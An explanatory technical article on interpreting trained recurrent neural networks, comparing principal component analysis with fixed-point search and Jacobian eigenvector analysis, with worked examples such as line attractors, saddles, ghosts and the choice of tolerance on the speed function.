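# Choosing a subspace for a trained recurrent network: fixed points and Jacobian eigenvectors compared with principal components

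## Network states, principal components and fixed points

A recurrent neural network receives a sequence one element at a time, and the activity of its hidden units at each step depends on their activity at the previous step. Engineers use these networks for text, speech and control problems, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of brain circuits. Training specifies which output should follow which input, but not how the network should produce it. Recording a trained network with a thousand hidden units therefore yields a thousand activity curves, but doesn't explain how the network produces its output.

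Researchers usually look at only a few directions in the space of possible activity, often two or three, since that is what a plot can show. There are two common ways to choose them. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which activity varies most. Fixed-point analysis finds states where activity stops changing or nearly does, determines how small disturbances there evolve, and keeps the directions in which they persist, grow or rotate. Both methods give a few vectors in the same space, and the resulting plots can look similar, but PCA requires only a recording of the activity, whereas fixed-point analysis requires the equations that generate it.

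### The network as a dynamical system

The activities of all N hidden units at time step t form a vector h(t), the state of the network. One equation covers every recurrent architecture:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t and F is the learned update function. In the simplest design, F(h, x) = tanh(Wh + Bx + b), where W holds the connection weights among hidden units, B holds the weights from the input, and b holds a constant offset for each unit. Gated designs such as the LSTM have a longer formula for F, but the update has the same form.

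Neuroscientists more often write the continuous-time version, dh/dt = f(h(t), x(t)), which gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) use it for both brain circuits and artificial networks in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*. Over a short interval Δ, the state moves from h to roughly h + Δ·f(h, x), so the discrete update does not change a state where f is zero.

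Their introductory example is a pendulum. Its state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, which together with any outside force determine what happens next. Plotting position against velocity as the pendulum swings gives a curve. The corresponding curve for a network is its trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through while processing an input. A network's state may consist of a thousand numbers instead of two, in which case the trajectory can't be drawn directly.

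Most networks also map the state to an output through a linear readout, y(t) = Ch(t). If the output is a single number, C has one row, and N − 1 independent directions of state space have no immediate effect on the output. Activity along those directions can still affect later outputs, because F may carry it into the readout direction.

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. In practice, analysts first move the origin to the average state or to a fixed point. Projecting a state onto the subspace keeps its coordinates within the subspace and discards the rest, so the choice of subspace determines what is discarded.

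### What PCA measures

To run PCA on a network, a researcher records its states over many inputs and computes their covariance matrix,

S = (1/(T−1)) Σₜ (h(t) − h̄)(h(t) − h̄)ᵀ

where T is the number of recorded states and h̄ is their mean. For any vector a of length one, the variance of the activity along a is aᵀSa. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the standard derivation: maximizing aᵀSa while holding the length of a at one leads to the equation Sa = σ²a. The best direction is therefore an eigenvector of S, a vector that S only stretches, and the stretching factor σ² is the variance along it. Because S is symmetric, its eigenvectors can be chosen mutually perpendicular. Ranked by σ², they are the principal components, PC1, PC2 and so on.

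The variances along all N components add up to the total variance of the hidden units. "Variance explained" is the share of that total belonging to the components a researcher keeps. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, the first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot retains over 95%. No other plane retains more variance or has a smaller summed squared distance to the data. They describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off for how much variance to keep. According to Vyas and colleagues, ten or twenty dimensions can represent the activity of a hundred recorded neurons in many brain areas while losing perhaps 5% of the variance. They recommend two- or three-dimensional plots for intuition only, and quantitative analysis in enough dimensions to capture nearly all the variance.

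The word "explained" overstates what PCA measures, because PCA ignores the order of the states. S is a sum over time steps, so shuffling the recorded states leaves S, the principal components and their variances unchanged. For example, a hidden unit that stays at −1 for 500 steps and then at +1 for 500 steps has the same zero mean and the same variance as one that flips between −1 and +1 at every step. PCA cannot distinguish the two, even though the first looks like a memory and the second like a clock.

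Clark, Livezey and Bouchard (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis*, tested PCA on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They embedded it in 30 dimensions and added noise that had no structure in time and was stronger in some directions than in others. When the noise variance dominated, the top three principal components mostly captured noise and missed the Lorenz trajectory. PCA recovered the trajectory only when the signal was much stronger than the noise. Their own method, which searches for the subspace in which the past best predicts the future, recovered it at much lower signal levels. A trained network run on a computer usually has no noise of this kind, but an input that moves the state a lot and has no effect on it a few steps later affects the covariance matrix in much the same way. Clark and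 colleagues also grant that PCA suits a researcher who wants to find shared variability regardless of its source.

### Fixed points and the Jacobian

A fixed point is a state h\* that the update leaves unchanged while the input is held constant: h\* = F(h\*, x). This input is often zero, but *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), which analyses networks during the delay after a stimulus, while they hold information about it, keeps the task's steady "fixation" input on. It also includes slow points, which the update changes only slightly. Finding either kind of point in a large network requires a numerical search, which the next section describes.

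At a fixed point nothing happens, so the interest lies in what happens nearby. Displace the state by a small vector δ. To first order,

F(h\* + δ, x) ≈ h\* + Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is the N-by-N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of unit i's next activity with respect to unit j's current activity. J is the best linear description of the update near h\*: it is the only matrix for which the error shrinks faster than δ itself. One step turns the displacement δ into Jδ, and t steps turn it into Jᵗδ, for as long as it stays small.

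If v is an eigenvector of the Jacobian J, with Jv = λv, a displacement along v stays on the same line and is multiplied by λ at each step, or by λᵗ over t steps. It decays if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1. If λ is negative, it also changes sign at each step. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the displacement rotates by a fixed angle per step while it shrinks or grows. The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of steps the displacement takes to shrink or grow by a factor of e. It is about 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5, 9.5 for 0.9 and 99.5 for 0.99, so small differences in λ near one make large differences in how long the displacement persists. In continuous time, the displacement decays if the real part of λ is negative and grows if it is positive.

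A simple example is a network with one hidden unit and no input, whose state follows h(t+1) = tanh(w·h(t)). Zero is a fixed point for every w, and the Jacobian there is w.

- With w = 0.5, any small displacement halves at each step. Zero is an attractor, a fixed point to which all nearby states return.
- With w = 2, displacements from zero double at first, so zero is a repeller. The growth ends at one of two new fixed points, near +0.96 and −0.96, where the derivative is about 0.17. Both are attractors, and the unit can now store one bit.
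- With w = 1, the linear approximation predicts that a small displacement will stay exactly as it is. In fact it shrinks, but very slowly: a state that starts at 0.1 is still near 0.08 after a hundred steps.

The case w = 1 needs care. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem as theoretical support for the method. The theorem guarantees that the full system behaves qualitatively like its linearization close to a hyperbolic fixed point. In discrete time, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has absolute value exactly one. But the directions that matter most for memory have eigenvalues very close to one, so the guarantee covers only a small neighbourhood or fails, and researchers have to check the approximation against the real network.

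With two or more units, a fixed point can attract along some directions and repel along others, which makes it a saddle. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013), which established fixed-point analysis for trained networks, gives a two-variable example in continuous time: dh₁/dt = (1 − h₁²)h₂ and dh₂/dt = h₁/2 − h₂. At the origin, the Jacobian has eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37. States approach the origin along one direction and leave along the other, towards an attractor at (1, ½) or another at (−1, −½), depending on which side of the saddle they pass.

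The same arrangement appeared in a network of 1,000 units that Sussillo and Barak trained to store three independent bits, each set to +1 or −1 by brief input pulses. Each of the eight memories was an attractor. Saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones lay between them, and as the researchers gradually weakened a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle before it settled. They combined the two methods by plotting the memories and saddles in the space of the first three principal components. But the pulses that switch the memories lie in other dimensions, so to show a single switch properly, they had to use the input direction as one of the axes.

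Fixed points are also worth studying because, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), their arrangement is conserved across networks trained on the same task, even though the networks' weights differ widely. The Jacobian's eigenvalues also stay the same when an analyst changes the coordinates of state space. Variance depends on the coordinates, so recording one unit's activity on a scale ten times larger changes the network's principal components.

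### A line attractor as a running total

Isolated attractors can store a choice among a few alternatives, but many tasks require a network to store a quantity. For example, a network that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable might keep a running total that rises with "great", falls with "horrible" and doesn't change with "the". The total must stay constant between informative words, whatever its value, so the network needs a continuous range of states in which it can remain.

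Two linear units are enough to build one:

h₁(t+1) = 0.75·h₁(t) + 0.25·h₂(t) + x(t)

h₂(t+1) = 0.25·h₁(t) + 0.75·h₂(t)

Without input, every state with h₁ = h₂ is a fixed point, and these states form a line. The Jacobian has eigenvalue 1 in the direction of the line, (1, 1), and eigenvalue 0.5 in the direction (1, −1). If the network starts at (0, 0) and receives one unit of positive evidence, its state jumps to (1, 0), then moves through (0.75, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375) towards (0.5, 0.5), where it stays. More positive evidence moves the state further along the line, and negative evidence moves it back. These fixed points form a line attractor because disturbances off the line decay while positions along it persist.

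Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found an approximate version of this mechanism in networks trained on real reviews, with a curve of very slow points in place of the exact line. Searching for fixed points in such a network finds the states it can hold in memory. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) makes the same point about its own evidence-accumulating networks, where the search finds every state of accumulated evidence that the network can store.

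The idea predates the practice of training networks and then analyzing them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues credit it to Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*. To hold the eyes still after a movement, the brain has to convert a brief velocity command into a lasting position command by adding up velocity over time. The neural integrator, a circuit in the brainstem and cerebellum, does this, and its activity persists at a level that depends on where the eyes point. Seung reinterpreted existing recordings as evidence that these persistent patterns form an attractive line of fixed points, one for each horizontal eye position. Single neurons lose their activity quickly, so the circuit needs positive feedback that offsets the loss almost exactly. Seung proposed that learning tunes this feedback.

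The two-unit example shows how precisely the weights must be tuned. Multiplying all four weights by 0.99 lowers the eigenvalue along the line from 1 to 0.99, so the stored total decays with a time constant of about a hundred steps. If the weights are multiplied by 1.01 instead, the total grows without limit.

It is still debatable whether the eye-movement circuit is a line attractor. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (2014) describes a model in which activity returns to the line at a slant, so that noise pushes it systematically towards the central eye position. The paper argues that, with enough noise, the circuit could appear to have a single fixed point. More generally, Khona and Fiete are confident in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* that the brain builds and uses continuous attractors.

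Suppose that at every step the two-unit network also receives a large, irrelevant random input that raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount. The running total is unaffected, because these inputs push only along (1, −1), where half of any disturbance disappears at each step. If they are large enough, though, most of the variance lies along (1, −1), and that direction becomes PC1. A researcher who keeps only PC1 sees large fluctuations but loses the memory. Ranking directions by the Jacobian still puts (1, 1) first, but it would do so even if no evidence ever arrived and the activity never moved along that line. PCA ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them, while the Jacobian method ranks them by what the network does with activity there.

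## Finding fixed points and slow points

To rank directions by the Jacobian, an analyst first needs states at which to compute it. For the two-unit running total, a little algebra gives every fixed point. For a network of 1,000 tanh units, the fixed points are the solutions of 1,000 coupled nonlinear equations, h\* = F(h\*, x). No general formula solves these equations, so the analyst has to search for solutions numerically.

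Holding the input constant and simulating the network until it settles finds attractors. Sussillo and Barak point out that running the equations backwards in time finds repellers just as easily, but that neither direction finds saddles. Near a saddle, some displacements grow in forward time and others grow in backward time, so a simulation in either direction leaves the saddle unless it starts in exactly the right place. A forward simulation may slow down near a saddle before moving on to an attractor. In the three-bit memory network, the memories are attractors, and a switch between two of them succeeds or fails at a saddle, so simulation alone misses the switching mechanism.

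### Minimizing the speed

Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimization problem. Their speed function, for a network in continuous time, is

q(h) = ½ |f(h, x)|²

For a discrete update, f(h, x) becomes F(h, x) − h, the change in h over one step. q is never negative and equals zero exactly at fixed points. Attractors, repellers and saddles are all minima of q, so an algorithm that moves downhill on q can find any of them, whether or not the network's own dynamics would lead there.

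The full procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task, record the trajectories, and draw a random sample of states from them as starting points. A single start isn't enough, because q usually has many minima and each descent ends in only one.
2. Choose a constant input x and hold it fixed for the whole search.
3. From each starting point, adjust the state h in steps that reduce q. The weights stay as training left them.
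4. Stop when q falls below a chosen tolerance or no longer decreases, and discard end points where q is still too large.
5. Merge end points that nearly coincide, since many starts lead to the same place.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and count its unstable eigenvalues, which tells attractors, saddles and repellers apart.

Step 3 needs the gradient of q, which is Jᵀf(h, x), where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. (In discrete time, J − I replaces J.) Plain gradient descent takes small steps against the gradient, which is slow when q is much steeper in some directions than in others. Sussillo and Barak therefore also used the curvature of q. The exact matrix of second derivatives is JᵀJ plus a term proportional to f. They used the Gauss–Newton approximation, which drops the second term. This approximation is accurate near a fixed point, where f is close to zero. When J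 is invertible, a full Gauss–Newton step changes the state by −J⁻¹f, which is the same as a step of Newton's method for solving f = 0.

Their two-variable system with a saddle at the origin, dh₁/dt = (1 − h₁²)h₂ and dh₂/dt = h₁/2 − h₂, is small enough to follow by hand. Both rates are zero only if h₂ = h₁/2 and either h₂ = 0 or h₁ = ±1, so the saddle and the two attractors are its only fixed points. The Jacobian at any state is

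J = [[−2h₁h₂, 1 − h₁²], [½, −1]]

At the saddle, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0, so one is positive and the other is negative. At the attractors, both eigenvalues are −1.

A simulation started at (0.2, 0.1) moves away from the saddle at the origin and ends at the attractor (1, ½). One Gauss–Newton step from the same state leads to about (−0.018, −0.009), and a second lands within 0.00002 of the saddle. Sussillo and Barak ran the corresponding experiment with several descents that started on simulated trajectories. Two reached the saddle, and the rest ended at an attractor.

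### Minima that are not fixed points

A descent on q stops wherever the gradient Jᵀf is zero, which can happen in three ways. The velocity f may be zero, which makes the state a fixed point. The whole Jacobian may be zero, which is unlikely in a large network because all N² derivatives would have to be zero at once. Or f and J may both be nonzero while Jᵀ maps f to zero. Sussillo and Barak found that most local minima in recurrent networks are of this last kind. They describe f there as a zero eigenvector of the Jacobian, although their formula for the gradient requires the transposed Jacobian. When Jᵀf = 0, no small displacement changes the component of the velocity along f to first order, so none reduces the speed to first order.

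A point is a true fixed point only if the velocity there is zero. Descent can also stop where the velocity isn't zero, so an analyst has to check the value of q at the end of every run.

Sussillo and Barak call a local minimum with q above the tolerance a ghost, and they illustrate it with a second system:

dh₁/dt = h₂ − (h₁² + ¼ + a)

dh₂/dt = h₁ − h₂

Setting both rates to zero gives (h₁ − ½)² = −a. When a < 0, the system has two fixed points, a saddle and an attractor. They approach each other as a increases and meet at (½, ½) when a = 0. When a > 0, the system has no fixed points, but q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where the velocity is −(a/2)·(1, 1) and q equals a²/4.

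The Jacobian at this ghost is [[−1, 1], [1, −1]]. Its eigenvalues are 0, in the direction (1, 1), and −2, in the direction (1, −1). (Both the preprint and the journal version of Sussillo and Barak's paper print the second eigenvalue as −√2, but the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is −2.) States near the ghost collapse quickly onto a line and then drift slowly along it. For small a, the drift past the ghost takes about 2π/√a time units. With a = 0.01 that is 63 time units, while the collapse has a time constant of half a unit. The network can therefore use the ghost to store something during a task that lasts five time units, but not during one that lasts a thousand.

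Ranking directions by time constant is misleading at ghosts where Jᵀf = 0 and f is not zero. J must be singular at such a point, so it has an eigenvalue of exactly zero (or exactly one in discrete time). The corresponding mode has an infinite time constant, however fast the state drifts past. How long the network can hold information there depends on the size of the drift, which the eigenvalue does not measure.

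When is it reasonable to linearize at a point that isn't fixed? Expanding the velocity around a slow point hₛ gives a constant term f(hₛ), a linear term Jδ, and a quadratic term that involves the second derivatives of f. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both of the others:

|Jδ| > |f(hₛ)|

|Jδ| > |½ δᵀf″(hₛ)δ|

The first inequality sets a minimum size for the displacement δ, because the drift is larger than the effect of a very small displacement. The second sets a maximum, beyond which the curvature of f makes the linear approximation inaccurate. The minimum is zero at a true fixed point but positive at a slow point, so the valid displacements around a slow point form a shell.

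In the ghost example, a displacement s·(1, −1) satisfies both inequalities when s lies between a/4 and about 2.8, a wide range when a is small. A displacement along (1, 1) satisfies neither, because the linear term is zero in that direction. The inequalities therefore justify the linear description of how states collapse onto the slow direction, but not of how they move along it. Sussillo and Barak keep the constant term in their equations for correctness and report that it was negligible in practice.

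They also argue that slow points deserve study in their own right. Few realistic tasks require unlimited memory, so training may not need to produce an exact fixed point, and in a noisy network a fixed point may be impossible to tell from a very slow point.

### Three trained networks

Sussillo and Barak ran their three-bit memory network through every possible transition between memories and drew 600 starting states from the resulting trajectories. They set the input to zero because the pulses are brief and they wanted to know what the network does after them. From these starting states, they found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were the memories. Two had four unstable dimensions each and no obvious use for the task, and states released near them travelled to three different memories. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable dimension.

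The eight memories can be placed at the corners of a cube, with each edge joining two memories that differ in one bit. A cube has 12 edges, so 16 saddles are more than the task needs, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak contrast this with hand-designed networks that store eight patterns, which have no such redundant saddles. Because of this redundancy, finding a fixed point does not establish that the network uses it. The experiment with weakened pulses was needed to show that one particular saddle mediates a switch.

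The second network had 200 units and produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. The input has to stay on during the search because the fixed points do not exist without it. For each of the 51 input values, Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state traces out. Each fixed point had exactly two unstable dimensions, which formed a plane where nearby states spiraled outward. The speed of rotation in that plane closely matched the frequency the network had learned to produce.

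This success is somewhat surprising, because the oscillating state stays far from the fixed point at the centre. A direct check of the second inequality showed that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along all 51 trajectories. The four slowest frequencies had a second fixed point outside the loop, which was set aside because the central one fitted the pattern of the other frequencies. That was sensible, but it relied on knowing how the other 47 cases worked.

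The third network shows why slow points matter. It had 100 units and received pulses with values between −1 and 1, separated by 5 to 30 seconds. After each pulse it had to output the average of the last two values. This requires storing two continuous quantities, the latest value and the one before, which an engineer would do with a plane of fixed points. The search found something close to that in the trained network, a two-dimensional sheet of points with q below 10⁻⁴. At every one of these points, the Jacobian had two eigenvalues near zero, and all its other modes decayed quickly.

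With a much stricter tolerance, only two points on the sheet remained, with q around 10⁻²¹. One attracted along both directions of the sheet, and the other attracted along one direction and repelled along the second. Sussillo and Barak treat them as fixed points but concede that they might be ghosts. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds from many places on the sheet, the states drifted slowly in a pattern organized by the two points. A normal trial took about 30 seconds, too short for this drift to matter much. An analyst who accepted only exact fixed points would find two isolated states in this network and might conclude that it can remember only one thing.

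Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights raised q across the sheet and created a new fixed point away from it. The stored values drifted more, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place and the average squared error remained below 0.01.

### Starting states

A descent usually ends at a nearby minimum, so the starting states largely determine which fixed points an analyst finds. If Sussillo and Barak had sampled their memory network only between pulses, after its state had settled, every descent would have started next to one of the eight attractors, and they would probably have missed the saddles. Sampling from real trajectories also keeps the search close to the states the network uses, where fixed points are most likely to matter for the task.

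Trajectories can be a poor guide to where fixed points lie. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) calculated the locations of fixed points in a standard model of a chaotic random network. The fixed points and the trajectories occupy separate shells of state space, so a state sampled from a trajectory is never close to a fixed point. The model was not trained on a task, and networks that store memories in attractors clearly behave differently, but trajectories may also be far from fixed points in networks whose activity stays irregular after training.

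An oscillating network has a milder form of the same problem, since its state circles the fixed point without visiting it. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to switch among four rhythms in response to a brief pulse, then examined two of the rhythms in one network. To find the fixed point that each rhythm circles, they started one search at the mean activity and five more at slightly perturbed copies of it. For each rhythm, all six searches converged on the same fixed point, and q fell below 10⁻¹⁸.

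Each of the two points had a single unstable pair of eigenvalues, with frequencies of 27.7 and 34.4 Hz. When Yamaguti and Nakamura let the network run freely from the two mean states, it oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz, so the linear predictions were 4% and 8% too high. Starting the search from six places within a tiny neighbourhood can show that a fixed point has no close neighbours, but it can't show what else the network contains. They chose this network out of 20 because the same units took part in both rhythms, so it illustrates a mechanism rather than a typical case.

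### The input held constant

A network's fixed points move, appear or vanish when its input changes, and the Jacobian's eigenvectors change with them. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator, each frequency has its own input and therefore its own fixed point and unstable plane. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's network, the input pulse ends before the rhythm is established, so both fixed points exist under the same zero input, and the pulse only determines which of them the state ends up circling. Although both networks switch frequency in response to input, an analysis with the input set to zero would explain only the second.

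Tasks with several stages require a separate search for each stage. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) studied a network that receives a direction, stores it and then responds. They treated each period of a trial (context, stimulus, memory and response) as a separate system with constant input. The context and memory periods had identical inputs, so in the task-trained network they must have identical fixed points. If a search finds different points in the two periods, the difference can come only from the starting states. The state is near the points that store a direction during the memory period, but has not yet reached them during the context period.

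If the input changes continuously, there is no single right value at which to hold it constant, so the analyst has to pick a typical value or the average. Networks with a second, changing memory have the same problem, because the analyst must also hold that memory constant before any state can count as fixed.

### The threshold on q

Values of q are easier to interpret as speeds. At a point with q = 10⁻⁴, the state moves at √(2q) ≈ 0.014 per time unit and would take about 70 time units to cover a distance of one at that speed. The same distance would take about 7,000 time units at q = 10⁻⁸ and about 70,000 at 10⁻¹⁰. Which of these points can be treated as fixed depends on how long the task lasts and how far apart the states the network must distinguish are.

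Sussillo and Barak used several thresholds on the same averaging network. They accepted points up to 10⁻⁴ to map the sheet and up to 10⁻⁷ to study the drift along it. To replace the network with local linear maps, they collected 2,000 points just below 10⁻¹⁰. They describe this last value as a compromise, because a stricter threshold gives better linear approximations but covers less of the sheet. When choosing a subspace, a strict threshold leaves only a few points, whose eigenvectors may not represent the rest of the sheet. A loose one yields hundreds of Jacobians, and *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* names choosing which point to expand around as one of the method's main difficulties. A threshold that is too loose also admits states that only lie on a slow stretch of a trajectory.

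Recent papers use widely different tolerances. Yamaguti and Nakamura accepted points below 10⁻¹⁰. Jamkhandi and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁵ for the network trained on a task, but 10⁻⁹ for models they had fitted to recordings from a monkey's motor cortex. In the fitted models, they found stable fixed points that clustered by the direction of the monkey's reach, and the activity ended near these points.

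These values of q are not directly comparable. Some authors, including Yamaguti and Nakamura, leave out the factor ½. At the same speed per unit, q is proportional to the number of units. The time step matters even more. If one update covers a fifth of a time constant, the state moves a fifth as far per step as per time constant, so q is 25 times smaller when computed per step.

That last correction applies to *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, which uses no fixed threshold. For each trained network and each of two memory delays, the researchers sampled 1,000 states, minimized q from all of them and kept the 100 slowest. The average cutoff was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ in the first delay and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ in the second. With their step of one fifth of a time constant, these cutoffs correspond to 3 to 4 × 10⁻⁵ on Sussillo and Barak's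 scale, close to the loosest threshold in the 2013 paper.

Keeping a fixed number of points makes every network contribute equally, but the cutoff then differs between networks, which affects the paper's main comparison. The researchers constrained each network's weights with one person's brain-connectivity data. They report that networks with a wider spread along the main axis of connectivity tended to have a smaller largest |λ| (correlations of −0.42 and −0.38 in the two delays). Those networks also had lower cutoffs, so their Jacobians come from slower points, and some of the difference in stability may reflect where the researchers measured it. Repeating the comparison with the same cutoff for all networks would show whether it does.

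Software packages have defaults for some of these choices. Golub and Sussillo released FixedPointFinder in 2018, a toolbox that takes a trained network and a set of starting states and returns fixed points and the linearized dynamics around them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* entry, it works with both PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common neural network libraries. Jamkhandi and colleagues used a modified version of it. Another package, rnntoolkit, has a finder of the same name whose defaults include a tolerance of 10⁻¹² on q, a limit of 5,000 iterations and a distance of 0.001 for identifying duplicates. It also excludes points that lie unusually far away, which removes irrelevant fixed points but could hide a relevant one if the starting states cover too little of the task.

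The same package uses single precision by default. Single precision stores about seven significant digits, so in a network of a thousand units, rounding errors alone can keep q from falling much below 10⁻¹². A tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, let alone the 10⁻³⁰ that Sussillo and Barak set for two of their networks, may require double precision. Otherwise the search may reject true fixed points because single precision can't represent them accurately enough.

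The distance for merging duplicates matters little when memories are isolated, because their fixed points lie far apart and almost any small value works. Along a line or sheet of slow points, there is no correct number of points to find, so the count depends on the merging distance and the number of starts. A count of 300 slow points is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives those two settings.

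### Exact solutions in piecewise-linear networks

For one family of networks there is a formula after all. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once an analyst knows which units are positive, the whole update is linear. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks of the form

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + W·max(0, h(t)) + b

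where A is diagonal and b is a constant. The signs of the M units divide state space into 2ᴹ regions. Within a region, the update is h(t+1) = Kh(t) + b, where K equals A plus the columns of W that belong to the positive units. If I − K is invertible, this linear map has exactly one fixed point,

h\* = (I − K)⁻¹b

The solution h\* is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in the region for which the analyst computed K. Otherwise it is a virtual fixed point, meaning that the equations used to find it don't apply at h\*.

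A network with one unit, h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + max(0, h(t)) + b, shows the difference between true and virtual fixed points. Its slope is 1.5 for positive states and 0.5 for negative ones. With b = −1, solving for the fixed point in each region gives 2 in the positive region and −2 in the negative region. Both are true fixed points, the first unstable and the second stable. With b = +1, the solutions are −2 in the positive region and 2 in the negative region. Both are virtual because they lie outside the regions they were solved for, and the state grows without limit from any start.

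A network with 100 ReLUs has about 10³⁰ regions, too many to check one by one, so Eisenmann and colleagues developed a search algorithm called SCYFI. It solves the fixed-point equation in one region and, if the solution is virtual, uses it to choose the next region. They report that this takes many orders of magnitude less time than an exhaustive search. The algorithm also finds cycles, in which the network repeats a sequence of states. They criticize methods that minimize a cost function for giving only approximate solutions and for scaling poorly with the number of dimensions. SCYFI computes fixed points exactly, but it chooses regions heuristically, so a finite search can still miss some.

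*Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* describes another alternative, which numerically follows curves through state space and aims to solve the fixed-point equations globally instead of from many local starts.

In *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extended the exact approach to continuous time, where the rate of change in each region is Kh + b and the fixed point is −K⁻¹b. Only P of the units in their networks are ReLUs and the rest are linear, which reduces the number of regions to 2ᴾ. They note that most of the solutions are virtual in practice.

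The formula also limits how simple a network can be. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, prove that a network needs at least Q regions, and so at least log₂Q ReLUs, to have Q isolated fixed points, provided that each lies inside a region and I − K is invertible there. A three-bit memory with eight attractors therefore needs at least three ReLUs, and reproducing all 26 fixed points of Sussillo and Barak's network would take at least five. Tamura and Tanaka tested their approach on tasks including two-bit and three-bit memories. Small networks rarely learned such tasks directly, so the pair trained larger ones and then made their ReLUs linear one after another, keeping the regions with different fixed points separate.

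For a line attractor, the case that matters for a running total, K has an eigenvalue of one, so I − K is not invertible and the formula cannot be used. If training produces an eigenvalue of 0.99 instead, the formula gives a single point, which may well be virtual. A list of true fixed points then gives no indication of the line attractor. The slow direction is still easy to find because K is the Jacobian at every state in its region. An analyst can compute the eigenvectors of K for each region that the network's trajectories visit, whether or not the region contains a fixed point.

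## Turning Jacobian eigenvectors into a subspace

A search for fixed points yields a list of states, each with its own Jacobian. In a network of 1,000 units, each Jacobian has up to 1,000 independent eigenvectors. To make a two- or three-dimensional plot, an analyst has to select a few eigenvectors at each state and then combine the selections from many states into one subspace.

### The linearized update as a sum over modes

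A direction can serve as a memory only if inputs can put activity there, so the linearization has to include the input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues start from a fixed point h\* under zero input, write Δh(t) for the displacement h(t) − h\*, and expand the update to first order in both the state and the input:

Δh(t) = J Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t)

The input Jacobian J_inp has one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. Its entries are the derivatives of each unit's next activity with respect to each input. (Here x(t) is the input that arrives during the step from h(t−1) to h(t).)

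For the simple tanh network, J = GW and J_inp = GB, where G is the diagonal matrix of the tanh function's slopes at the fixed point, with entries 1 − (h\*ᵢ)². A unit with activity close to +1 or −1 has a slope close to zero, so it barely responds to an input even if its input weight is large. Because the slopes depend on the fixed point, one input can have different effects at two fixed points of the same network. The same slopes multiply the inputs in the continuous-time linearization in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*.

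Because the equation is linear, the effects of successive inputs add up, and an analyst can follow each one separately. An input x contributes Jᵏ J_inp x to the state k steps after it arrives. To evaluate Jᵏ, write J = RΛL, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and L = R⁻¹. The columns of R are the right eigenvectors rₐ, and the rows of L are the left eigenvectors lₐ. Since LR is the identity matrix, lₐ·rₐ = 1, and the dot product of lₐ with every other right eigenvector is zero. Any displacement d is therefore the sum of the parts rₐ(lₐ·d), and each step multiplies part a by λₐ. This gives

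Jᵏ J_inp x = Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (lₐᵀ J_inp x)

Each term of the sum is a mode with three factors. The number lₐᵀ J_inp x is the amount of the input that enters the mode, λₐᵏ is the fraction that remains after k steps, and rₐ is the direction of the remaining activity in state space.

These factors can vary independently. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fits linear models to recordings from monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots. The first factor, which the paper calls the load, was largest on modes with |λ| between 0.7 and 0.8, not on the slowest ones. So which mode matters most depends on the delay. If an input has a load of 3 on a mode with λ = 0.8 and a load of 1 on a mode with λ = 0.98, the faster mode holds more of the input for the first five steps,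 and the slower one holds more after that.

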